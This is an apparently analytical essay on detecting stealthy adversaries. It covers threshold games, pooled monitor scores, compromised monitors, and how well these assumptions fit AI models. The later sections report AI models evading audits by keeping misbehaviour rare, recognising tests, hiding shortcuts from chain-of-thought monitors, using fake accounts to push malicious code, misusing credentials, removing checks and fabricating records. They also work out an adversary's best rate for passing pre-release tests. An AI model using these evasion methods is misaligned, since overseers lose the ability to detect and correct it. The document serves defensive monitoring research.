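An attacker can have similar control over the sensors of an industrial plant. A detector predicts each measurement and raises an alarm if the difference between prediction and measurement exceeds a threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that can replace the measurements and knows the plant and the detector well enough to set the detector's input exactly. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible without crossing the threshold, and gains nothing if the detector catches it. The operator chooses among several thresholds. A lower one limits the damage but causes more false alarms.

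Suppose there are two thresholds. False alarms cause the operator a loss of 1 unit per period at the low threshold and 0.1 at the high one. The largest attack that stays below the low threshold does 2 units of damage, and the largest that stays below the high one does 5.

- If the operator always uses the low threshold, its total cost is 1 + 2 = 3.
- If the operator always uses the high threshold, its total cost is 0.1 + 5 = 5.1.
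- If the operator uses the high threshold 40% of the time, both attacks do 2 units of damage on average. False alarms cost 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the total is 2.64.

The damage is the same as with the low threshold, and the whole improvement again comes from fewer false alarms. In equilibrium the attacker uses the larger attack 18% of the time, which leaves the operator indifferent between the two thresholds.

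Umsonst and colleagues prove exactly when a random threshold belongs to an equilibrium. If switching from the highest threshold to the next one down would add more loss from false alarms than the expected damage from the largest attack, the operator should always use the highest threshold. Otherwise, an equilibrium with a random threshold exists. The expected damage accounts for the chance that there is no attacker. In the example, the low threshold adds 0.9 units of loss from false alarms and the largest attack does 5 units of damage, so randomising makes sense only if the operator puts the probability of an attacker at 0.9/5, or 18%, or more. Below that, the operator accepts the full 5 units of damage if an attack happens, because the loss from extra false alarms would outweigh the expected damage.

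### What does randomness cost?

Random audits depend on keeping the draw secret. In the 3-and-1 example, suppose the adversary learns each day which act the reviewers will check. It then commits the other one, and the expected harm is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. That is twice the intended loss and worse than the loss of 1 under the fixed rule. If the adversary learns the draw on more than a third of days, the company would do better to check the larger act every day, even if the adversary knows it will.

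A random threshold is harder to keep secret the longer it stays in force. Umsonst and colleagues point out that the threshold does not affect the measurements their attacker sees, and that past thresholds don't help predict the next one because each is drawn independently. But changing the threshold requires reconfiguring the plant, which can be expensive, so operators will do it rarely. Their model assumes that each attack ends before the next change. An attacker that could test the detector with small, harmless disturbances would have time to find the current threshold.

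A new draw for every payment solves that problem but lets a fraudster keep retrying. If a €700 payment passes only 10% of the time, the fraudster has a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts. The bank therefore has to block the card, or at least record the attempt, after it flags a payment.

A random rule limits only the average harm. If reviewers check the larger act on three days out of four, chosen at random, an adversary that commits it on a given day has a 1/4 chance of doing the full 3 units of harm. A company that could not survive a loss of 3 should check the larger act every day, even though this raises its average loss.

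**Uneven treatment.** If two honest customers each make a €140 payment, a random threshold may stop one and let the other through purely by chance. A fixed limit of €70 would stop both payments and harm more customers overall, but the bank could tell each of them which rule applied, and they could avoid it next time. With a random threshold, the bank can explain only the probability of being stopped.

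**Accountability.** It is also harder to check whether the defender has followed a random rule. Suppose the reviewers check only the larger act for ten days in a row. They may have neglected the smaller act or taken a bribe to ignore it, but honest draws would produce the same record about 6% of the time. An outside supervisor needs a long record or access to the draws. The company could seal its draws in advance and open them after the checks, so that the adversary couldn't see them beforehand but the supervisor could later compare them with what the reviewers did. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomising device.

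Such a device also holds the inspector to the announced odds. Without it, an inspector who expects the other side to comply would rather save the inspection, just as the nuclear inspector would rather ignore a high total.

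## What if monitors are biased, correlated, compromised or watched by the adversary?

Pooling evidence works because independent errors tend to cancel. The guarantees so far mostly assume that the defender knows how harmless instances score, that scoring errors are independent, that every monitor reports its true score, and that the adversary acts before it can see the errors. When one of these assumptions fails, a larger pool may add almost no evidence, or may turn a small mistake into a false alarm with high apparent confidence.

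### Bias

Suppose the defender believes that harmless scores average 0, but they really average b. The sum of n scores is then too high by nb, or b√n standard deviations, since the sum's standard deviation is √n. A bias of 0.01 is negligible in a single score, but in a pool of 10,000 it shifts the sum by one standard deviation and raises the sum test's false-alarm probability from 5% to 26%. In a pool of a million, the shift is ten standard deviations, and a false alarm is practically certain.

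The scores alone are not enough to tell whether such an alarm is false. In a pool of 10,000, a bias of 0.03 gives the same distribution of scores as 10,000 acts of strength 0.03.

Ker encountered monitor bias when pooling tests for messages hidden in pictures. The detector's average error was 0.00018 of a picture's capacity across the 14,000 photographs in the main trials, but often 0.005 or more in some other kinds of picture, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed. Ker reports that in any large pool, a bias of this size overwhelms the pooled tests with false alarms, because it looks the same as hidden data filling 0.5% of every picture's capacity.

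In the earlier trials, detection began to work when NB² reached about 0.001, where N is the number of pictures and B is the share of their capacity that the message fills. By that measure, a bias of 0.005 starts to cause trouble in a pool of about 40 pictures. A bias of 0.00018 would start to cause trouble only at about 31,000 pictures, far more than the 4,000 in the largest pools of the main trials.

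The sum test is sensitive to errors in the mean, but other fusion rules depend on other features of the harmless scores. The table gives each rule's false-alarm probability in a pool of a million harmless scores. The defender has set every rule to a 5% false-alarm rate, believing the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| True distribution | Sum of scores | Number of scores above 2.33 | Largest score |
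|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.01, standard deviation 1 | nearly 100% | 85% | 5% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.05 | 6% | nearly 100% | 18% |

Higher criticism looks for an excess at every cut-off, so it would raise a false alarm in both rows.

The bias varies with the source of the pictures. The defender can remove it by first training the detector on harmless pictures from the same source, but may not know the source. Ker suggests two remedies for that case.

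The first option is to choose the largest plausible bias and subtract it from every score. This prevents the false alarms but misses faint misbehaviour, because an adversary can stay within the allowance, just as it could when the company knew only an upper limit on the harmless alert rate. With a million scores, a true bias of zero and an allowance of 0.01, an adversary can hide misbehaviour with a total strength of 10,000.

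The second remedy is to treat the average of harmless scores as unknown and look only for scores that stand out from the rest of the pool. This can still reveal a few full pictures, whose scores form a separate cluster, but not a message spread evenly over all the pictures.

The formula for χ², which measures how clearly harmful scores differ from harmless ones, shows what the second remedy costs. For normal scores and acts of strength μ,

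χ² = exp(μ²) − 1 = μ² + μ⁴/2 + μ⁶/6 + …

The first term, μ², is the evidence in the pool's average, which an unknown bias removes. It makes up 2% of χ² for acts of strength 2.33, but 96% for acts of strength 0.3. At low misbehaviour rates, the number of acts an adversary can hide is proportional to 1/√χ². The second remedy therefore lets the adversary hide about 1% more strong acts, but nearly five times as many faint ones.

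A defender who can obtain m harmless instances from the same source can estimate the bias and subtract the estimate. The estimate has an error of its own, so for the sum test the pool is worth only

nm / (n + m)

instances with a known average. A million transcripts judged against 10,000 known to be harmless are worth about 9,900. Beyond that point, more harmless examples help far more than a larger pool.

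### Correlation

Scores can also err together. An update to the monitor or an unusual batch of tasks may push thousands of scores up at once. Suppose every score has variance 1 and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The sum then has variance

n + n(n − 1)ρ,

where the second part comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If misbehaviour adds δ to every score, it raises the sum by nδ. In standard deviations, the shift is

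δ √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ).

With independent scores it would be δ√n, so the correlated pool is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent instances. With ρ = 0.01, a pool of 10,000 is equivalent to about 99 independent instances, and no pool is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 100.

This breaks the square-root law for the sum test. The standard deviation of the sum now grows in proportion to n instead of √n, so the total that an adversary can hide does too. The next table assumes that harm is proportional to the total strength of all acts and that an alarm undoes all the harm. The last two columns show the adversary's best total when the sum test has a false-alarm probability of 5%.

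| Scores in the pool | Independent scores it is worth at ρ = 0.01 | Best total if independent | Best total at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 146 | 1,470 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,460 | 146,000 |

These figures apply when the defender knows about the correlation and has raised the threshold to match. A defender who treats 10,000 such scores as independent has a false-alarm probability of 43% instead of 5%.

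Correlations too small to detect in individual pairs of scores still matter. A correlation of 0.0001 makes a pool of 10,000 scores only about as informative as 5,000 independent ones. The defender can detect this correlation by comparing the sums of many harmless pools. If each score has a variance of 1, the sums would have a variance of 10,000 under independence, but about 20,000 with this correlation.

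The damage depends on how the adversary spreads its acts. One way to produce equal correlations is to give each score two parts:

xᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) zᵢ.

W is a random error that the whole pool shares, and zᵢ is an independent error. The shared error acts like a bias that varies randomly from pool to pool. Subtracting the pool's average removes it, with the same drawback as before. In a pool of 10,000, 50 acts of strength 6 are still easy to detect after the subtraction, but the signal from 10,000 acts of strength 0.03 is removed along with the shared error. For acts of a fixed strength such as 2.33, a test that ignores the average keeps nearly all of the evidence, so the square-root law still holds.

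If scores are correlated only within groups, the loss is smaller. Suppose 10,000 transcripts come from 100 accounts with 100 transcripts each, and ρ is 0.01 within an account and zero between accounts. The pool is then equivalent to about 5,000 independent transcripts. Adding accounts of the same size raises that number in proportion, so the law holds again for the sum test too.

The same formula applies to several monitors that score one instance. Ten equally good monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent monitors, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. Splitting the false-alarm budget among correlated monitors keeps false alarms within the budget but leaves part of it unused. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recommends instead using the largest of the monitors' standardised scores, with a threshold set on harmless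 data that all the monitors have scored.

### Compromised monitors

An adversary who controls a monitor can also make it report falsely. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) studies how often the adversary should do so. (A "Byzantine" component is one that may misreport.) In the paper's simulations, 20 monitors answer the same series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of several radio channels is in use. An honest monitor is wrong 10% of the time. A compromised monitor forms its answer in the same way, then reverses it with a probability that the adversary chooses.

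A compromised monitor that reverses every answer pushes the defender hardest towards the wrong decision, but it is also easy to recognise. A defender who knows that the monitor does this can undo the reversal and learn as much from it as from an uncompromised monitor. A monitor that reverses a random half of its answers gives the defender no information, even after the defender has identified it.

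The defender's best rule is to pick the series of true answers that makes the reports most probable, averaging over which monitors might be compromised. This calculation depends on the reversal rate, which the defender has to guess. The guess and the true rate are the two moves in a zero-sum game whose payoff is the probability of a wrong answer.

| Compromised monitors | Questions judged together | Adversary's reversal rate in equilibrium | Errors, best rule | Errors, majority vote |
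|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 4 | 50% | 0.04% | 1.7% |
| Exactly 8 | 4 | 100% with probability 0.82, otherwise 50% | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| Exactly 9 | 4 | 100% | 5.5% | 27.9% |
| Exactly 6 | 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| Exactly 8 | 10 | 50% with probability 0.92, otherwise 100% | 0.04% | 12.6% |
| Exactly 9 | 10 | 50% or 100%, about equally often | 0.16% | 27.9% |
| Each with probability 40% | 4 | 100% | 19.2% | 23.9% |
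| Each with probability 40% | 10 | 100% | 18.7% | 23.9% |

With few liars or many questions, the defender can tell who is lying, so the adversary does better to send pure noise. With nine liars and only four questions, the liars are hard to identify, so constant lying works best for the adversary. Judging ten questions together instead of four cuts the error rate against nine liars from 5.5% to 0.16%. A majority vote doesn't improve with more questions because it takes each one separately.

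The last two rows look much worse because the number of liars is itself random. With a 40% chance of each monitor being a liar, liars outnumber honest monitors 12.8% of the time and equal them 11.7% of the time. When most monitors are liars that reverse everything, the false answers look true, and when the split is even, the defender has to guess. These two cases give an error rate of 12.8% + 11.7%/2, or about 18.6%, which is nearly all of the error in the simulations. Limiting how many monitors an adversary can capture therefore helps more than a cleverer fusion rule.

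In the model, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whereas misbehaviour is usually rare. Compromised monitors also all have the same reversal rate and act independently. Abrardo and colleagues point out that an adversary who could see the monitors' raw observations could concentrate on the doubtful cases, where a false answer is most likely to matter. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) extends the work to longer series of questions and to networks without a central fusion point.

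*Secure Detection* (Ren and Mo, 2018) gives the attacker much more freedom. Several sensors take repeated measurements to settle a question whose answer doesn't change, such as whether a system is normal or abnormal. The attacker knows the answer, controls c of the sensors and can make them send any numbers, coordinated in any way. The defender knows c but not which sensors the attacker controls.

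After k rounds of measurement, the worst-case error probability falls roughly as exp(−Ck). The defender tries to raise the rate C and the attacker tries to lower it. If the attacker controls c sensors, the equilibrium C is the rate the defender would get if all the sensors were honest but the 2c best ones were left out.

The attacker does this by dividing the 2c best sensors into two groups of c, A and B. If the true state is normal, it captures group A and makes those sensors report as if the state were abnormal. If the true state is abnormal, it captures group B and makes those sensors report as if the state were normal. In both cases, A's reports indicate an abnormal state and B's a normal one, so the defender learns nothing from either group.

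The defender's best rule is to measure how improbable each sensor's record would be if the state were normal, ignore the c most improbable records and add up the improbabilities of the rest. The defender then does the same for the abnormal state and chooses the state with the lower total.

In one example, Ren and Mo use ten sensors that give yes-or-no readings. In the normal state, each sensor reads "yes" 20% of the time. In the abnormal state, five of them read "yes" 60% of the time and the other five 80%. The last column below gives the estimated number of rounds needed to reduce the error to one in a million, ignoring factors that matter less as rounds accumulate.

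| Compromised sensors | Rate C | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 75 |
| 5 | 0 | no number is enough |

Buying a few excellent sensors among many poor ones wastes money, because the best 2c add nothing to the guarantee. Ren and Mo prove that, whatever the budget, a defender can spend all of it on one well-chosen type of sensor and still get close to the best possible C. The shortfall is less than the contribution of one sensor of the type that gives the most information for its price.

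When monitors measure different things, some combinations are more dangerous than others for an attacker to control. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) scores subsets of data sources by the harm an attacker who controls them could do to a later prediction, so that the defender knows which to audit first. In a test on crop-yield data, 6 of the 31 possible subsets let an attacker do harm that a linear detector could not detect.

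**Combining ready-made detectors.** Even when every detector is honest, each may recognise only certain attacks, and the defender may not know which attack is coming. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) consider a defender who has several detectors for altered images but no data to train a new one. Each detector gives a probability that an image is altered. For each image, the defender takes a weighted average of these probabilities, choosing the weights that minimise the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average and any one detector's output.

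When there are only two possible verdicts, the minimax mixture depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities that the detectors assign. Suppose three detectors assign probabilities of 1%, 5% and 90% to an attack. Their average is 32%, but the minimax mixture gives about 42%. Ten more detectors at 5% would lower the average to 11% and leave the mixture unchanged. This helps when only one detector recognises the attack, but it also lets a single faulty detector cause false alarms. If every working detector assigns 1% and a faulty one assigns 100%, the mixture gives 51%.

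The claim that the rule is optimal assumes that at least one detector is effective against each attack. For a new kind of attack, Granese and colleagues give only an upper bound on the error, which depends on how far the attack is from the known ones. For defenders who have training data, *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) instead alternates between training the detectors and training the component that weights them, each time against adversarial examples. It argues that adding detectors helps as long as each does better than guessing, though the gain is small if they all make the same mistakes.

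### An adversary that sees the data first

In most of the games so far, the adversary chose its acts before random error entered the scores, so even an adversary that reacted to past scores could not foresee the error in the next one. *Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) studies an adversary that sees the complete data, errors included, before deciding what to change. This fits a forger who alters genuine measurements before handing them over.

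A genuine sample X consists of n independent standard normal scores. The adversary looks at X, picks a list of changes t from a fixed set T of permitted "tricks", and hands over X + rt, where r sets the size of the changes. The defender sees only the result and has to fix in advance a region of samples to accept as genuine. The defender succeeds at size r if

- the region contains a genuine sample with probability at least 90%, and
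- with probability at least 90%, no permitted trick can move the genuine sample into the region.

The *detectability radius* r(T) is the size up to which some changes can escape every test of this kind. The defender can always detect larger changes.

If the adversary may make any changes whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at least r, the radius is about 2√n for n scores. A genuine sample of 10,000 scores has a length very close to √10,000, or 100. The adversary can reverse the sign of every score, which is a change of length about 200. The result has exactly the distribution of a genuine sample, so no test can detect it. A change of length 210 is easy to detect, because adding it to a sample of length 100 always produces a sample of length 110 or more, and genuine samples are almost never that long.

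An adversary that must choose its changes before seeing the scores can alter them far less without being caught. A change of length 20 raises the sum of the squared scores by 400 on average. The standard deviation of that sum is about 141, so a simple test on it would usually detect the change. An adversary that sees the scores first can make a change ten times as long with no risk of detection.

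An adversary that changes only one score has a smaller advantage. It can reverse the sign of the most extreme score, and the sample will again have the same distribution as a genuine one. In a pool of n = 10,000, this moves the score by about 2√(2 log n), or 8.6, which is twice the boundary for a single act by an adversary that cannot see the scores.

Mendelson and colleagues prove a general formula that covers both cases. For highly symmetric sets of tricks, the radius is about twice the *scaled Gaussian width*,

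E[ max over t in T of (g · t)/‖t‖² ],

where g is a random list of n standard normal numbers, g · t is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. "Highly symmetric" means that if the set contains a trick, it also contains every trick that changes the same scores and is at least as long. The upper half of the result, that larger changes are detectable, holds for every set of tricks and extends to data that are not normal.

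Without the symmetry, the formula can greatly overestimate the radius. Suppose every trick has length 1 and must change the first score by exactly ½, up or down. The defender can then test only the first score, so the radius stays roughly constant as n grows. The scaled Gaussian width still grows as √n because it includes all the directions the defender doesn't need to check.

To correct this, Mendelson and colleagues introduced the *focused width*. The defender needs a set of directions where every trick makes a clear change along at least one of them. The focused width is the smallest Gaussian width such a set can have. They proved that the defender can detect any change larger than a certain multiple of this width. They also conjectured that the focused width matches the radius up to a constant factor whenever the set of tricks contains the reverse of each trick.

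### A test with stripes

The conjecture is false, and the counterexample builds on an argument about tossing coins. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies an adversary that moves scores up or down by a fixed amount a. For example, if the adversary has to move every score and a is 1.5, we can colour the number line in alternating black and white stripes 1.5 wide, with a black stripe centred on zero. A genuine score falls on black about 57% of the time, like a slightly biased coin. Moving a score up or down by 1.5 always puts it on a stripe of the other colour.

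Among 10,000 genuine scores, about 5,710 are on black, and the adversary's moves reduce that to about 4,290. The adversary knows all the scores and can choose the direction of every move, but none of its choices affects the count. The defender raises an alarm when fewer than half of the scores are on black.

This simple version depends on the adversary having to move every score. An adversary that could leave a well-chosen 14% of scores in place would bring the count back to 5,710.

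The coin gets closer to fair very quickly as the stripes narrow. With moves of 0.5, a genuine score falls on black about 50.0000002% of the time, and the defender would need a pool of around 10¹⁷ scores to notice the bias. The smallest move the defender can detect therefore shrinks very slowly with the pool size n, roughly as 1/√(log n). If the adversary had to fix its moves before seeing the scores, the smallest detectable move would be about n^(−1/4), because moves of size a add a² to the average squared score. Ignoring constant factors, these limits are 0.27 and 0.03 for a pool of a million scores.

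Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, replaces the stripes with a smooth wave and computes

F(x) = cos(πx₁/r) + … + cos(πxₙ/r).

Moving a score by any odd multiple of r reverses the sign of its cosine. F is usually positive for a genuine sample, so it is usually negative for an altered one. Huang proves that the focused width for this set of tricks is always √(2/π), or about 0.80, while the detectability radius falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/√(log n). The ratio of the width to the radius therefore grows without limit, which contradicts the conjecture.

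For normal scores, the gap matters little in practice. Huang's upper limit on the radius is 1.13 for 10,000 scores and 0.90 for a million, and it drops below the focused width only at about 25 million. The gap grows much faster for scores with a Laplace (double-exponential) distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The focused width for these scores is 0.71, but the cosine test works for moves of 0.33 with 10,000 scores and 0.10 with a million. With n scores, the ratio of the focused width to the radius grows at least as fast as n^(1/4).

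The focused width fails here because it measures only how far a change moves the sample in various directions. The cosine test instead uses the fact that every move must be an odd multiple of the same number. Huang says that, for a general set of tricks, nobody yet knows how to build a test that accounts for geometry, arithmetic patterns, the distribution of the data and an adversary that has seen the sample. There is also no general formula for the radius.

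### Replacing part of the data

More complete results exist for an adversary that can replace a limited share of the data with whatever it likes. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies a detector that decides which of two known distributions a sample came from. The detector compares the sample's histogram with each distribution, chooses one if it fits closely enough, and otherwise abstains. Abstaining counts as an error only if the data is untouched.

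In two of the three models, chance determines which observations the adversary may replace. An adversary that sees the whole sample before writing the replacements gains no lasting advantage in these models over one that writes them without seeing it, because the best achievable error probabilities shrink at the same exponential rates against both. In the third model, the adversary also chooses which observations to replace, and the limits require a different calculation.

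*Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (Li and Neykov, 2026) considers this kind of adversary in a problem closer to monitoring, in which the defender tests whether the average of many noisy measurements differs from zero. The adversary can inspect all the measurements and replace up to a known share of them. Replacing just one can move a plain average to any value, so the sum test offers no protection.

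Earlier work found near-optimal tests for some cases where the defender knows what form a real signal could take. Those tests require computing how well a few directions can approximate the whole set of possible signals, which can be impractical. Li and Neykov give an efficient way to approximate this quantity for a broad class of signals. The resulting test needs a stronger signal than the best earlier guarantees require, but only by a factor that grows as a power of logarithms.

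## How well do the assumptions fit AI models in use?

An adversary that chooses how often to misbehave must be able to keep to a very low rate. Leading AI models can already do this fairly accurately when asked, at rates low enough for a modest audit to miss. This does not mean that they would use the ability to escape detection.

Many copies of one model can also follow the same plan without communicating. If each copy independently misbehaves with the same probability ε, their scores follow the sparse mixture from the theory.

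### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer reads m randomly chosen transcripts of a new model before release and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate is ε, this happens with probability

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≈ exp(−εm).

The probability falls to 5% when εm is about 3. A clean test therefore rules out only rates above about 3/m with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

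| Transcripts read, none harmful | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful transcripts at that rate among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The rule assumes that the readers recognise every harmful transcript. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/m.

An adversary that knows the number of test transcripts, m, can choose its rate of misbehavior, ε, to suit the test. Suppose one harmful transcript in the test stops the release, and a released model produces N transcripts. The expected number of harmful transcripts after testing is then εN(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is highest when ε is about 1/m. With 1,000 test transcripts and ten million later ones, an adversary using that rate passes the test 37% of the time and produces about 3,700 harmful transcripts on average, counting failed tests as zero. Testing ten times as many transcripts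 cuts this maximum to about a tenth.

### Forecasting behaviour that the test never showed

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of a yes-or-no result. A model may refuse a request ten times in a row and still have a one in ten thousand chance of complying. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

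Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Drawing on the theory of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C n^(−k),

and they fit the constants C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A thousand queries without a single harmful answer would then warn the developer that 100,000 queries will probably include one that works about a tenth of the time.

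To test the method on misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give a specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 others, 86% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

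A second experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The researchers' forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that a query has the same elicitation probability in both settings. A misbehavior rate that changes in response to testing breaks this assumption. If a model misbehaves only when a certain customer's name appears, its probability may be close to zero for every query without that name. The ten highest values in a test that lacks the name would then give no sign of the higher probability. Jones and colleagues did not study such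 shifts, but they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries. They also suggest running the method on live traffic, where test and use are less likely to differ.

### Models that recognise a test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

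Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves only when it does not consider that it may be in a test. Only 40 of 1,000 clean test transcripts would then carry information about the rate in use, and the highest plausible rate for transcripts like those 40 would be about 7% instead of 0.3%. The AISI figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would elsewhere.

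Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect, because they use tools that read a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

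AI models can behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six OpenAI models respect warnings in a test and in similar real work on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

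The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought they should be resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. If the result holds more widely, a rate measured in a test can be too high or too low, and the developer can't correct it without knowing what the model believed about the test's purpose.

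This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

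Counting written remarks about tests may also become less useful. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about feedback and oversight as training went on, and warns that they may stop writing this reasoning down.

Developers can also use AI auditors with plenty of computing power to search for misbehaviour. OpenAI's auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. These searches reveal kinds of misbehaviour that a monitor should recognise, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that they do not show how often it occurs in real work.

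### Do monitors keep recognising misbehaviour?

Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions and often its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training usually rewards only the final result, so this reasoning may contain an intention to misbehave that the agent has learned to keep out of its answers.

Training that does act on the reasoning can remove this evidence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

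*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. When Google hid the reasoning from the penalty in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, and no released model came from it.

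In the theory's terms, the penalty made the acts weaker but not rarer. Suppose a monitor that reads only the reasoning gives an openly discussed shortcut a strength of 2.33 and a silent one a strength of 0. The average strength then falls from 0.888 × 2.33 ≈ 2.1 to 0.636 × 2.33 ≈ 1.5. In the running example, this raises the adversary's best number of acts from about 33 to about 47. If an adversary could keep every act silent, this monitor would be useless, and the defender would have to rely on the actions alone.

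A drop in alerts could therefore mean either that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. Google reports that alerts about serious misbehaviour during its teams' coding work fell by almost 80% with a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives some separate evidence for the first explanation, reporting that Carbon tried to cheat in only 0.4% of cases on a benchmark of computer tasks and never succeeded.

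Google also says that it avoids training models against its monitors, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. But a company may still train against its monitors by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this kind of mistake at Anthropic, though it adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on written reasoning.

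A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even if that reasoning has never been penalized. In a simulated security exercise, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI did not explain the drop in detection or give the number of records.

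More data can never lower the *best possible* detection probability at a fixed false-alarm rate, because a rule can ignore the extra data. So the monitor in this exercise used the reasoning badly, unless its false alarms also became rarer. It may have accepted plausible excuses. A defender can guard against this by adding a second monitor that sees only the actions and splitting the false-alarm budget between the two. Exame also mentions other experiments in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

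Some excuses are wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident with the fake accounts in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that treats the stated reason as true would score such an act as less suspicious than it is.

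A defender can estimate how much a monitor misses by testing it on known cases. UK AISI tested a monitor for cheating this way, on examples people had identified by hand, and still treats the detected rates as lower limits. If a monitor misses 19% of violations, the true number is about 1.2 times the number it finds, and if it misses 51%, about twice. This correction fails if new violations are harder to recognise than the known ones. That is a growing concern, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

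### Which transcripts belong in one pool?

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A confirmed harmful act by one copy is therefore evidence about all of them, whereas catching one fraudster reveals little about other fraudsters. The developer can also withdraw or retrain all the copies together. If the developer audits a random 5% of transcripts and withdraws every copy after the first catch, the copies complete an average of 19 harmful acts in total before that catch, rather than 19 each.

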